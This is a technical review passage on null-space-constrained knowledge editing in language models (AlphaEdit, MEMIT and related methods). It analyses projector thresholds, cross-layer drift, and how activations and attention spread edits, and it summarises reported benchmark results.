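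Fang and colleagues report contrary evidence. They added the projection to three existing editors: MEMIT; PRUNE, which limits how far the edits can distort the weight matrix; and RECT, which discards the smaller entries of each update. Editing scores improved by 28.24% on average and scores on general language tasks by 42.65%. This directly tests adding a projector, and the gains are far larger than anything in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

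The two sets of results may be compatible because they start from different editors. MEMIT's formula has no penalty on the size of an update, whereas AlphaEdit's has one with or without P. A projector could help a lot when nothing else keeps updates small, but add little when a size penalty already does. Comparing AlphaEdit with MEMIT cannot isolate the projector's effect, because AlphaEdit's formula adds both P and the size penalty and removes the penalty on K0.

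A second experiment by Fang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the projector does almost nothing. They built K0 from progressively smaller samples and then made the usual edits. On Llama 3, cutting the sample to a tenth, or 10,000 keys, lowered CounterFact efficacy only from 98.90% to 95.21%, but specificity fell by almost 12 points, from 67.88% to 56.12%. Removing the projector entirely should presumably lower specificity at least as much. Yang and colleagues found a difference of less than 3 points, though with half as many edits. Running AlphaEdit without P in the original setting, with the same λ, would show which result holds there.

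The small sample also shows why an exact null space is not enough. Ten thousand keys can span at most 10,000 of Llama 3's 14,336 dimensions, so at least 4,336 directions were empty for that sample. They were empty only because the sample was too small, and keys for other facts could still have components in them. An update in those directions causes no leakage on the stored keys but may still change the answers to neighboring questions.

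The reproduction by Suresh and Hariharan doesn't settle the disagreement. They say their experiment measures the effect of the projection step, but they compare each model before and after editing and never turn the projector off, so their results don't show which part of the method produces the scores.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of switching off the projector only on the edits and their neighbors, so their results don't show whether it helps preserve general abilities or matters more in longer runs. Fang and colleagues did test general abilities, but they didn't compare results with and without the projector while holding AlphaEdit's size penalty constant.

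### Choosing τ

Trying several thresholds takes little extra compute once the decomposition exists. Yang and colleagues needed 10.8 hours on one graphics processor to collect AlphaEdit's key statistics and decompose the matrices for all five edited layers. Changing τ only changes which eigenvectors are used to build P, so it makes sense to save all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, not just P.

The leakage formula gives a starting value. If the eigenvalues come from an average over keys, the root-mean-square change per key is at most √τ‖ΔP‖. A developer who can tolerate a change of ε and expects an accumulated update of norm N should therefore start with

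τ = (ε/N)².

For ε = 0.02 and N = 2, this gives τ = 0.0001. The tolerance should be small relative to the layer's normal output, since the same absolute change matters more in a layer with small outputs. Because N is only known after editing, the developer has to estimate it beforehand and rebuild P if the actual update is larger than estimated.

The next check is whether the projector keeps enough of each new key to store the new facts. For a new key k, ‖Pk‖²/‖k‖² is the share of its energy that remains after projection. If this share is close to zero for many keys, the update will be too weak or, if λ is small, will have to be very large. The developer can then raise τ and add the penalty from *BetaEdit* to limit the extra leakage this allows.

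The final values of τ and λ should come from trial edits, first at several values of τ with λ fixed, then at several values of λ with τ fixed. One run should use no projector, to show how much of the protection comes from P. Measuring leakage on a second set of keys, not used to build P, also helps. If leakage is much higher there than on K0, the stored sample is too small or too narrow, and lowering τ will not fix that.

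Another person can reproduce or judge the choice if the developer records the following for each edited layer:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number and source of the stored keys, and their token positions | Directions can look empty because the sample is small |
| Sum or average, and numerical precision | The same τ can allow 316 times as much leakage, and rounding can distort tiny eigenvalues |
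| τ, λ and any weight μ on K0 | The size penalty can affect the result more than the projector does |
| Number of directions removed, and share of energy retained | A projector near the identity may still remove most of the energy |
| Share of each new key's energy that P leaves | A low share explains weak edits |
| Norm of the accumulated update, and leakage on stored and held-out keys | Together they show whether leakage comes from large updates, leaky directions or a poor sample |
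| Efficacy and specificity with P on and off | The difference is the projector's own contribution |

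## Changing several layers: how earlier updates move later inputs

Leakage from one layer changes the vectors that reach every later layer. If the later layers have updates too, those updates act on inputs that differ from the ones used to compute their projectors. The combined change in the model's output can exceed the sum of the changes that each update causes alone. Someone who checks the layers one at a time will miss this excess.

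### The cross term

Take two linear layers with nothing between them, and write Δ⁽¹⁾ and Δ⁽²⁾ for their updates after projection. For an input k, the edited network returns

(W⁽²⁾ + Δ⁽²⁾)(W⁽¹⁾ + Δ⁽¹⁾)k = W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾k + W⁽²⁾Δ⁽¹⁾k + Δ⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾k + Δ⁽²⁾Δ⁽¹⁾k.

W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾k is the original output, and W⁽²⁾Δ⁽¹⁾k and Δ⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾k are the effects of each update alone. The cross term, Δ⁽²⁾Δ⁽¹⁾k, is the second update acting on the change caused by the first. A test of the first layer measures Δ⁽¹⁾k, and a test of the second layer on keys from the original model measures Δ⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾k, so neither test measures the cross term.

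For example, suppose both weight matrices are the identity, so that the original network returns its input, and the stored keys are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). K0K0ᵀ then has an eigenvalue of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.02 along the second. With τ = 0.02, each layer's projector treats the second coordinate as empty, so an update can respond to that coordinate only. Let the first layer's update add the second coordinate to itself, and let the second layer's update add twice the second coordinate to the first. On the stored key (1, 0.1), the results are:

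| Updates applied | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | none |
| First layer only | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.1) |
| Second layer only | (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Both | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1) |

The separate changes add up to (0.2, 0.1). The remaining (0.2, 0) is the cross term, which arises because the first update doubles the coordinate that the second update responds to.

The cross term is a product of two updates, so it matters most when both are large. In the example, halving both updates halves the separate changes but cuts the cross term to a quarter of its size.

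### How drift builds up

Let k be the original key at some layer, d the upstream drift there, and e the length of d. After editing, the layer's output differs from the original by

(W + Δ)(k + d) − Wk = (W + Δ)d + Δk.

The length of this difference is at most ‖W + Δ‖e + ‖Δk‖, where ‖W + Δ‖ is the largest factor by which the edited matrix can stretch a vector. The nonlinear function that follows can increase the distance between two vectors by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, L is 1. The drift at the next layer therefore satisfies

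e⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ ≤ L(‖W⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾‖ e⁽ˡ⁾ + ‖Δ⁽ˡ⁾k⁽ˡ⁾‖).

The first part carries earlier drift forward and includes the cross term, Δd. The second part is the layer's own leakage on that key. In the two-layer example, the drift entering the second layer is 0.1, the largest stretch is about 2.41 and the leakage is 0.2, so the limit is 0.44. The actual change has length 0.41.

Call L‖W + Δ‖ the layer's gain. Applying the inequality layer after layer multiplies each layer's leakage by the gains of all the layers after it, and the final drift is at most the sum of these products. If every layer's leakage is zero, so is the sum, which agrees with the lemma of Wang and colleagues. But suppose five layers each add a leakage of 0.01 and have a gain of 1.2. The limit is then

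0.01 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + 1.2⁴) ≈ 0.074,

compared with 0.05 if the gain were 1. The first layer's leakage has roughly doubled by the end, while the last layer's is still 0.01. With a gain of 2, the limit would be 0.31.

Sahbi and Zhan (2021), in *FFNB*, derived a bound with a similar structure for image classifiers that learn new classes in an approximate null space. Each layer contributes the size of its new weights times the old data's component in the supposedly empty directions, and the weights of the layers above multiply that contribution. The bound also sums these contributions over training steps. Because it grows with depth, they expect more forgetting in deeper layers, and they suggest weight decay to keep the new weights small.

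Such bounds describe a worst case, in which the drift always lies in the direction that the next matrix stretches most and every layer's contribution points the same way. With a gain of 1, five contributions of 0.01 at right angles would add up to only 0.022, compared with 0.05 if they were aligned. The nonlinear function can also remove drift, as when it sets a coordinate to zero both before and after the edit. The bounds are more useful for comparing layers than for predicting the damage, since they show that leakage in early layers has the most opportunity to grow.

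The residual stream affects the gain because it carries drift through each block in full, and any resulting change in the attention and MLP outputs is added to that drift. If this change is at most G times as long as the drift, the gain is at most 1 + G. For example, a change up to a fifth as long as the drift gives a gain of at most 1.2. Without a residual stream, a layer with small weights could shrink the drift almost to nothing, but here the drift persists unless the change in the attention and MLP outputs happens to cancel it.

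Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, found that the norm of the MLP's output was 40% to 70% of the norm of the whole block's output in a Llama 3.2 model. The MLP's contribution is therefore substantial, but this ratio does not determine G, which depends on how much the output changes when the input changes. Llama's MLPs also multiply two functions of the same input, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs. Getting a number therefore requires estimating the gain on the activations that actually occur.

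### Why later projectors miss most of the drift

A projected update has little effect on a stored key because the key has only a small component in the directions that P keeps. The drift may have a large component in those directions. The projectors that Yang and colleagues examined for Llama 3 removed only a few dozen of 14,336 directions. If the drift were spread evenly over all 14,336, more than 99% of its squared length would lie in directions where the later update can act.

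Building P from K0K0ᵀ adds to the problem, because K0K0ᵀ uses the keys themselves rather than their deviations from the average key. If the keys have a large part in common, that part supplies much of the energy, and P protects its direction. The drift is the difference between two keys for the same prompt, so the common part largely cancels. In the example, both stored keys have 1 as their first coordinate, and the drift, (0, 0.1), lies entirely along the second. The drift is a tenth as long as the key, but its component in the unprotected direction is as large as the key's, so the second layer's disturbance doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

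This is likely in a real model, but not certain. The drift comes from the same up-projection and nonlinear function as every other key, so part of it may lie along directions in which keys usually vary, and P protects some of those directions. A developer can measure the unprotected share of the drift, d, at each edited layer as ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖².

### Spreading one edit over several layers

MEMIT spreads an edit across several layers because earlier work had found that smaller parameter changes make editing more robust. AlphaEdit adopts this procedure, which corrects for drift in the new facts but not in the stored ones. Before each layer's update, MEMIT recomputes the new facts' keys and divides the remaining gap by the number of layers left. In Llama 3, if layer 4 closes too little of the gap, layers 5 to 8 get larger shares. The stored keys are not corrected in this way, so at layer 8 AlphaEdit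 combines new keys computed after four layers have changed and a projector computed from the original model.

Even with this correction, the new facts fall short of their targets. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with AlphaEdit on Llama 3, about 33% of the planned change at layer 8 was still missing after all five updates. Each layer produced only about half of its share of the change on the new key, and the attention and MLPs in between changed the direction of what it did produce before it reached layer 8.

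The first failure could account for most of the gap. If every layer delivers half its share and nothing is lost on the way, the fraction still missing after five layers is

0.9 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25.

The same calculation gives 50% for one layer, 38% for two and 31% for three. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern when they edited one, two, three and five layers, with the gap shrinking each time but never closing.

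A layer falls short because the penalties in the editing formula hold the update back to a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, extend this result from a single edit to sequential editing, where

s = (Pk)ᵀ(I + PKpKpᵀP)⁻¹Pk,

so a new key that overlaps with earlier edits gets a smaller s. The value varies widely from fact to fact. Among 500 sampled edits, the 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th on ZsRE and four to five times on CounterFact.

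Enlarging every update by the same factor is therefore a poor remedy. Chen and colleagues tried a range of factors and found that larger updates raised efficacy but lowered specificity. The combined score was highest at a factor of 0.9, which makes the updates slightly smaller than AlphaEdit's, even though AlphaEdit's updates already missed their targets.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, studied the error that spreading causes in the weights. Let R be the full gap at the last edited layer, R* the change that would be ideal for an earlier layer, and m the number of layers from one to the other. They prove that the ideal update and the actual one differ by at most

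(‖R* − R‖ + m‖R‖)‖Q‖,

where Q is the part of MEMIT's formula that depends only on the keys. They conclude that the error grows with distance from the last layer.

The factor m overstates this growth. The earlier layer receives R/(m + 1), which differs from R by m/(m + 1) times R, so m/(m + 1) can replace m in the bound. For layer 4, with layer 8 as the last, this lowers the factor from 4 to 0.8. The better support for their conclusion is that the measured ‖R* − R‖ increased with distance in their tests.

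A companion lemma covers sequential editing by adding KpKpᵀ to the formula for Q. Li and colleagues infer from this that errors also grow with the number of edits. But KpKpᵀ is inside an inverse, so increasing it tends to make Q smaller. They also report this growth in experiments, so the effect may be real, but the lemma doesn't explain it.

### Evidence about protected behavior

A missed target leaves a new fact less firmly in place but doesn't necessarily change old facts, and a method can improve one result without affecting the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, provide a test that measures both. Their method makes edits one at a time but yields exactly the same weights as solving for all of them together. This equivalence holds for a single layer, or for several layers with independent objectives. It fails when MEMIT spreads edits across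 layers, because later edits change the earlier layers and make the data already recorded at later layers out of date.

To see how much this matters, they made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in three ways. The batch version solved for all the edits together. The other two added them one by one. With fixed targets, gradient descent searched for each fact's target vector in the original model, and with dynamic targets it searched in the model as edited so far. All scores are percentages:

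| Version | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrases | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE paraphrases | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 92.1 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 85.9 | 36.9 |
| Fixed targets | 89.7 | 48.2 | 9.0 | 88.8 | 83.7 | 37.4 |
| Dynamic targets | 93.8 | 48.1 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 89.9 | 37.8 |

The batch version also takes its targets from the original model, so the outdated data probably explain why fixed targets score about 2.5 points lower on efficacy than the batch version. Dynamic targets more than make up this loss, beating the batch version by 7 points on ZsRE. Specificity varies by only 0.7 points on CounterFact and 0.9 on ZsRE.

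This suggests that refreshing targets mainly helps the new facts. It doesn't show that cross-layer effects are harmless to the old ones, because all three versions changed several layers and so were exposed to upstream drift. They also used MEMIT's formula, which has no projector, so the test can't show whether it matters when the projector P was computed. Liu and colleagues report no error margins, so the small differences in specificity are hard to interpret.

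Chen and colleagues also found that recall of new facts can improve considerably while neighboring answers stay at nearly the same level. They replaced AlphaEdit's layer-by-layer targets with a joint optimization of all the edited layers, then scaled the updates until specificity was nearly the same, at 77.85% compared with 77.59%. Success on paraphrased prompts rose from 90.05% to 95.58%.

Measurements of hidden states test protection more directly, because they run prompts through the whole edited model. Fang and colleagues reduced the states before and after editing to two dimensions and measured how much the two distributions overlapped. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to other editors made the shift smaller. Li and colleagues plotted the states for 1,000 random factual prompts and saw smaller shifts when they edited two layers instead of the full range. But two distributions can overlap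 even if the states for individual prompts have moved a long way. These comparisons also don't separate a layer's own leakage from the drift it receives from earlier layers.

Liu and colleagues also tracked leakage during editing, but like *BetaEdit* they measured it on the original K0, which leaves out upstream drift.

The two-layer example suggests a more direct test. We can run the stored prompts through the original model, the fully edited model, and versions that each have only one layer updated, then subtract the sum of the single-layer changes from the full change. In the example, this gives (0.4, 0.1) − (0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, 0), which is the cross term. In a real network, the result contains every interaction between edited layers and nothing else. With five edited layers, the test takes seven passes over the prompts.

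### Editing fewer layers

If only one layer changes, there is no cross term, and no later projector can be out of date. But that layer's update must produce the whole edit, which was previously spread over five layers. Suppose this makes its leakage five times as large, or 0.05 in the earlier calculation. If the edited layer is the last of the five, the limit on the final drift is 0.05, compared with 0.074 when all five change. If it is the first, the four layers after it can raise the drift to 0.10. Concentrating the edit therefore reduces the worst case only if the edited layer is late enough or its leakage grows less than fivefold.

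Single-layer editing seems to work for small numbers of edits. Li and colleagues used the first 200 CounterFact facts to edit one layer of Llama 3 at a time, and specificity stayed close to the original whichever layer they edited. Efficacy was on average more than three times as high when they computed a target for that layer directly as when they gave it only its share of a larger edit.

For longer runs they recommend two layers. When they computed a separate target at every layer of Llama 3, gradient descent took 25 steps at layer 4 and 11 at layer 5. It took fewer than one on average at layer 6 and none after that, so two updates were enough to produce the new answers. Their method, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the usual range and computes a target for each. Specificity on CounterFact after 2,000 edits changed as follows:

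| Model | Editor | Full range of layers (%) | Two layers with BLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 51.56 | 83.77 |
| Llama 3 | AlphaEdit | 67.88 | 75.24 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 63.64 | 74.61 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 75.48 | 75.23 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 60.50 | 67.13 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 66.39 | 76.63 |

Specificity rose in five of the six cases and stayed level for AlphaEdit on GPT-J. On Llama 3, MEMIT with BLUE did better than AlphaEdit with BLUE, although MEMIT has no projector. We can't attribute the gains only to editing fewer layers, because BLUE also changes how each layer gets its target. Editing two layers with MEMIT's usual shares would separate these effects.

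BLUE searches for a target vector twice per fact instead of once, and Chen and colleagues describe this search as the most computationally demanding stage of editing. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that BLUE saves time and memory overall.

The best layers to edit may also differ from fact to fact. *LOKI* (2026) criticizes the usual choice of layers because it rests on tests of one architecture and one dataset. Those tests restored ten consecutive layers at once, but the effect was attributed to the middle one. *LOKI* instead selects layers separately for each edit. Over many edits, however, this could change more layers in total than a fixed range would, creating more opportunities for drift.

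### Rebuilding the later projectors

Another option is to update one layer, run the stored prompts through the edited model, and build the next layer's projector from the keys that layer now receives. The next update then has little effect on the layer's output for those keys, which removes most of the cross term.

In the two-layer example, the first update turns the stored keys into (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The eigenvalue along the second coordinate rises from 0.02 to 0.08, which is above the threshold, so the new projector blocks the second update completely. The output then changes by (0, 0.1) instead of (0.4, 0.1). The drift from the first layer remains because the new projector preserves the second layer's response to the shifted keys and does not restore the original keys. This protection also prevents the second layer from contributing to the edit.

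Rebuilding the last four projectors would add almost 9 hours to every round of editing, or about 170 hours to a run of 20 batches, if each layer takes an equal share of the 10.8 hours that Yang and colleagues needed for five layers. Using fewer prompts would reduce this time but make the null space less reliable. A faster compromise is to measure the drift after each round and rebuild a projector only when the drift becomes large.

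*EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projector during editing, but it does so to extend protection to the facts edited so far. Adding their keys to K0 doesn't correct for upstream drift, which requires recording the old keys again.

### Refreshing the targets

Dynamic targets add the least computation of any repair, because each fact needs a search for its target vector anyway. The main drawback is that developers can't compute all the targets in advance, since each search needs the model as the previous edits left it. The Qwen3-8B results show that dynamic targets mostly benefit the new facts.

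DOW-KE adjusts the updates to all the edited layers together, using the edited model's final answers instead of intermediate targets, so the optimization accounts for losses between layers. This requires backpropagation through the whole model with every update in place.

On Llama 3, DOW-KE reached a specificity of 78.86% on CounterFact, compared with 67.88% for AlphaEdit. Most of that gain comes from choosing protected directions by their share of the keys' energy, rather than from the joint optimization, since AlphaEdit with the same rule scored 77.59%. The loss in the joint optimization covers only the new facts and a general prompt about each edited subject, so it doesn't directly penalize the drift that the updates cause on the stored prompts. A developer could add a sample of the stored prompts to the loss, but each step would then take more computation.

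## Using the model on new inputs: activation functions, attention and normalization

Even if an edit changes only one layer and its projector is exact, the edited model's output on a new prompt can differ from the original model's. The projector keeps the layer's output unchanged for any weighted sum of the stored keys. But a prompt that combines parts of stored prompts doesn't usually produce such a sum, because the activation functions, attention and normalization used to compute keys from text are all nonlinear.

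### Activation functions

Suppose a network's first layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The stored inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole plane, so a projector for the first layer would block every update and that layer stays as it is. The second layer receives (1, 0, 1) for the first stored input and (0, 1, 0) for the second, where the ReLU has turned a −1 into 0.

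Now add c · (1, 0, −1) to the second layer's weights. This update is at right angles to both vectors, so the projector lets it through at any size. On other inputs it has these effects:

| Input | Vector reaching the second layer | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1), stored | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.1c |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | c |
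| (0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | −c |

The input (1, 1) is the sum of the stored inputs, but its hidden vector is (1, 1, 0), while the stored hidden vectors add up to (1, 1, 1). The output therefore changes by c even though the first layer did not change. Positive multiples of a stored input stay protected here because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but negative multiples lose this protection.

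Without the ReLU, the stored input (0, 1) would give (0, 1, −1), and the projector would reject this update. It would allow only multiples of (1, −1, −1), which don't change the output for any input. The ReLU therefore both makes an effective edit possible and lets that edit affect new inputs.

Leakage on the stored inputs is exactly zero for every value of c, so measuring it there does not reveal the leakage at (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the stored inputs would protect it, but the second layer would then have three independent keys in three dimensions, which would leave no null space for an update.

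Many current models have a gated MLP, which applies a nonlinear function φ to one projection of a vector h and multiplies the result by another projection of h. The key is φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, if a single unit's key is ReLU(h₁) · h₂, it is 0 when h is (1, 0) or (0, 1) but 1 when h is (1, 1). A unit that responds only when two features occur together has a key of zero on every stored prompt if each prompt contains just one of them.

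Adila and colleagues give a first-order formula for how a small shift d in h passes through such an MLP. With a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h, the key moves by about

(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ (W_g d) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u d).

Both terms depend on h, so the same shift can move the key a lot for one token and not at all for another. In the single-unit example, adding t to the second coordinate changes the key by t at (1, 0) but leaves it unchanged at (−1, 0). If the original key was one of the stored keys, the edit's effect on the shifted input is ΔP times the change in the key. How much the edit affects a new prompt therefore depends on how far its key moves into directions that P leaves open.

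### How far keys move in practice

The key for a subject can change a lot when the surrounding text changes. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared keys for the same subject in Llama 2, using 100 CounterFact examples. They measured the whitened similarity kᵀC⁻¹k\*, where k\* is the key used for the edit and C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, and scaled it so that the original key scores 1.0. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered the score to between 0.2 and 0.9, and rephrasing the subject generally lowered it below 0.4.

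In ROME, this score is the fraction of the requested change that a key receives, because the update is a multiple of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. A key that scores 0.4 receives 40% of the change. ROME averages the key over short random prefixes, but this evidently doesn't make it stable enough for long contexts.

The result concerns edited facts, but protected facts get their keys from the same computation. C⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which ordinary keys have little energy, and the projector P allows edits in those directions. A low whitened similarity therefore suggests that when a known fact is asked about in a new context, its key at the edited matrix may have a component that P does not protect.

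*SUIT* (2025) examines what new keys have in common with edited ones by splitting each key into a part that differs between entities, such as people and places, and a part that stays similar across them. The test used Llama 3 after 1,000 CounterFact edits, at the first edited layer, where there is no upstream drift. On questions about neighboring subjects, AlphaEdit's update acting on the shared part produced a change with 81% of the squared size of the whole change, compared with 68% for MEMIT. On the edited prompts themselves, the figures were 46% for AlphaEdit and 28% for MEMIT.

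An edit can thus spread to an unrelated subject because both subjects' keys contain the same general information. The figures are proportions, so they don't show how large the changes were. *SUIT* also offers a repair that keeps AlphaEdit's null-space threshold but makes the update respond almost only to the entity-specific part of the key. With this repair, the shared part's figure on neighboring questions fell to 2%.

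In that experiment, *SUIT* had a specificity of 74.2% and AlphaEdit had 31.0%, while efficacy was above 97% for both. The specificity test is stricter than the usual CounterFact score because it includes only facts the model could produce before editing and requires the model to produce them again. Part of the gain may come from how *SUIT* chooses its target vectors, which also differs from AlphaEdit's method.

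### Attention to changed or added tokens

Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors, called values, from that token and the ones before it:

oᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and come from a score, or logit, for each pair of tokens. Each logit depends on both tokens' vectors. With two tokens whose values are +1 and −1 and whose logits are equal, the output is 0. There are three ways to change it without touching any of attention's parameters:

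| What changes | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| The first logit rises by 0.2 | 0.55, 0.45 | about 0.10 |
| The second value goes from −1 to −0.8 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A third token arrives with value +1 and the same logit | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |

An edit to an earlier layer can shift the attention logit or the value by changing another token's vector. The token that receives the average can then pick up the edit from that other token, even if it had a stored key at the edited layer and its own vector came out of that layer unchanged.

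A new token changes the original model's output too, so the change is not damage in itself. But the next edited layer receives a vector outside its stored inputs, and from that layer on, the original and edited models can give different results.

Because these models attend only to earlier tokens, only the words before a subject can alter its key. A stored fact is therefore best protected when its subject opens the prompt, and most at risk when the subject appears late in a long conversation.

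### Evidence that an edit spreads through attention

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested this route by making one edit at a time to GPT-J. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, one test asks where the Louvre is. Another asks the same question after a sentence that states the edit, and a third asks for the tower's color. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model rated the true answer above the edited one:

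| Question | Original model | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring subject, asked alone | 82.43 | 79.45 | 82.52 |
| Neighboring subject, after a sentence stating the edit | 61.99 | 30.42 | 30.55 |
| Another property of the edited subject | 79.73 | 11.94 | 17.44 |

MEMIT did no harm on the standard test in the first row, but the edited model's score on neighboring questions fell by half when the edited subject appeared earlier in the prompt. The added sentence is itself misleading, though the original model still scored 62% with it.

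To find the cause, Wang, Tang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the true answer rose by 28.6% on one of the two failing tests and by 739.2% on the other, while the probability of the edited answer fell by 54.0% and 89.6%, respectively. ROME had changed only one MLP matrix, so it had altered the attention weights indirectly. The harm was greatest when some attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) gave too much weight to the last token of the edited subject.

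The algebra of a single matrix helps explain why the third test is the hardest. Questions about the tower's location and its color give almost the same key at the subject's last token, so the edited matrix adds almost the same vector for both. Later layers have to use that vector in answering only one of the questions. No projector on the edited matrix can distinguish the two questions, because it would have to treat one key in two ways.

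Neither ROME nor MEMIT uses a null-space projector, so these figures don't measure how badly AlphaEdit would do. But AlphaEdit must also change the vector at the subject's last token for an edit to work, and later tokens can attend to the changed vector in the same way. Running the three tests on an AlphaEdit model would measure the size of the effect.

### Context that favors the old answer

Text added before a prompt can also weaken an edit, even if it doesn't mention the edited subject. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*) made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and tested them with and without a sentence before each prompt. They counted an edit as successful only if the generated text contained the new answer and not the old one. Success was 90.9% with no added sentence, 72.7% when the sentence contained a word related to the old answer,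 and 46.4% when it contained the old answer itself. A sentence containing the new answer raised success to 93.6%.

Copying may explain some of the fall to 46.4%, since a model that repeats the old answer from the sentence fails the test. It is less likely to explain the fall to 72.7%, where the sentence contains a related word but not the old answer. In a separate comparison with shorter outputs, success was 86.5% after sentences with a related word and 92.4% after random ones, so the content of the sentence matters as well as its presence. The related word also received the most attention in its sentence far more often than expected by chance.

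As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose searching for each target vector with several distracting prefixes in front of the prompt and penalizing differences between the resulting hidden states. This raised success from 46.4% to 55.4% after a sentence with the old answer, and from 72.7% to 83.1% after one with a related word. Specificity hardly changed, at 34.8% compared with 34.7%, so the method stabilizes new facts without protecting old ones.

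Retrieved documents are another kind of new context, and here the harm extends to facts that nobody edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT and then asked it about facts that had not been edited. With each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, although the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 62.75% to 60.50%.

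Anand also applied the saved updates one layer at a time. Before editing, the model's preference between its remembered answer and a false one in a passage varied widely from fact to fact. All five updates together reduced the spread of these preferences by 38%, but any one alone changed it by no more than 3%. This is consistent with the interaction between layers that produces upstream drift, but it doesn't show that attention is responsible, because Anand didn't measure attention weights. AlphaEdit scored 2.9% with the retrieved documents, but its MMLU score had fallen to chance, so the 2.9% reflects general damage to the model more than a problem with context.

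### Conditions that keep attention unchanged

Lu and colleagues derived two conditions for training prompts in a frozen image classifier. These conditions keep the attention output for the image tokens unchanged. Each layer discards the prompts' outputs, so prompts can influence the image tokens only through that layer's attention.

Let the rows of T be the prompts, D the change to them, and N the layer's normalization. Leaving out constant biases, the image tokens receive

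S_X V_X + S N(T) W_v.

S_X V_X is the contribution from attention among the image tokens, and S holds the attention weights from the image tokens to the prompts. Changing T affects this expression in two places, because S also depends on T through the logits Q W_kᵀ N(T)ᵀ, where Q comes from the image tokens and W_k is a frozen matrix. Solving for D directly would involve the exponentials in the attention weights and products of D with itself.

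Lu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the logits to stay the same. That fixes all the attention weights, so only S N(T) still has to be preserved. This approach is stricter than necessary, because different logits can sometimes produce the same output, but it gives two linear conditions once D is outside the normalization.

Moving D outside requires an assumption. If every prompt keeps its mean and standard deviation, then N(T + D) differs from N(T) by D, with each row divided by that prompt's standard deviation and each column multiplied by a fixed gain. Lu and colleagues then arrive at

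Q W_kᵀ Dᵀ = 0 and S D = 0.

A model with several attention heads has to meet these conditions for every head. The first keeps each prompt's change from affecting the logits, and the second makes the changes to different prompts cancel in the weighted average. One projector on each side of D enforces both conditions.

The last step of the derivation drops the gains from the first condition and the standard deviations from the second, which is not valid in general. The gains belong between W_kᵀ and Dᵀ and can be dropped only if they are all equal. The standard deviations belong between S and D and can be dropped only if all the prompts have the same one. Including these factors in the two matrices before computing their null spaces would correct the error.

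In practice the conditions are approximate anyway. Only a penalty keeps the means and standard deviations steady, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is not an exact solution. They treat small singular values as zero and let a small part of the unprojected update through so that the model can learn new tasks more easily. The protection still reduced forgetting considerably, measured here as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

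| Benchmark | No protection | Logit condition only | Both conditions and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 12.33 | 6.91 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 17.36 | 10.27 | 4.91 |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 19.41 | 8.14 | 5.06 |
| DomainNet, 10 tasks | 25.65 | 10.89 | 8.54 |

The logit condition alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on every benchmark, so much of the damage in these models seems to come from changes in where the image tokens attend.

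The same conditions don't apply unchanged to an edited language model. The tokens changed by the edit are part of the text, so their vectors pass on to every later layer instead of disappearing after one. The edit must also alter what some later tokens receive through attention, or it would have no effect. A condition on attention could therefore cover only selected questions and contexts.

Wang, Tang and colleagues take a softer approach for language models. While searching for the new target vector, they penalize changes in the attention heads that drift most. This improved the scores on the two failing kinds of question by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, but lowered edit success by 0.19%. The method limits attention drift on the prompts used in the search, with no guarantee for other prompts.

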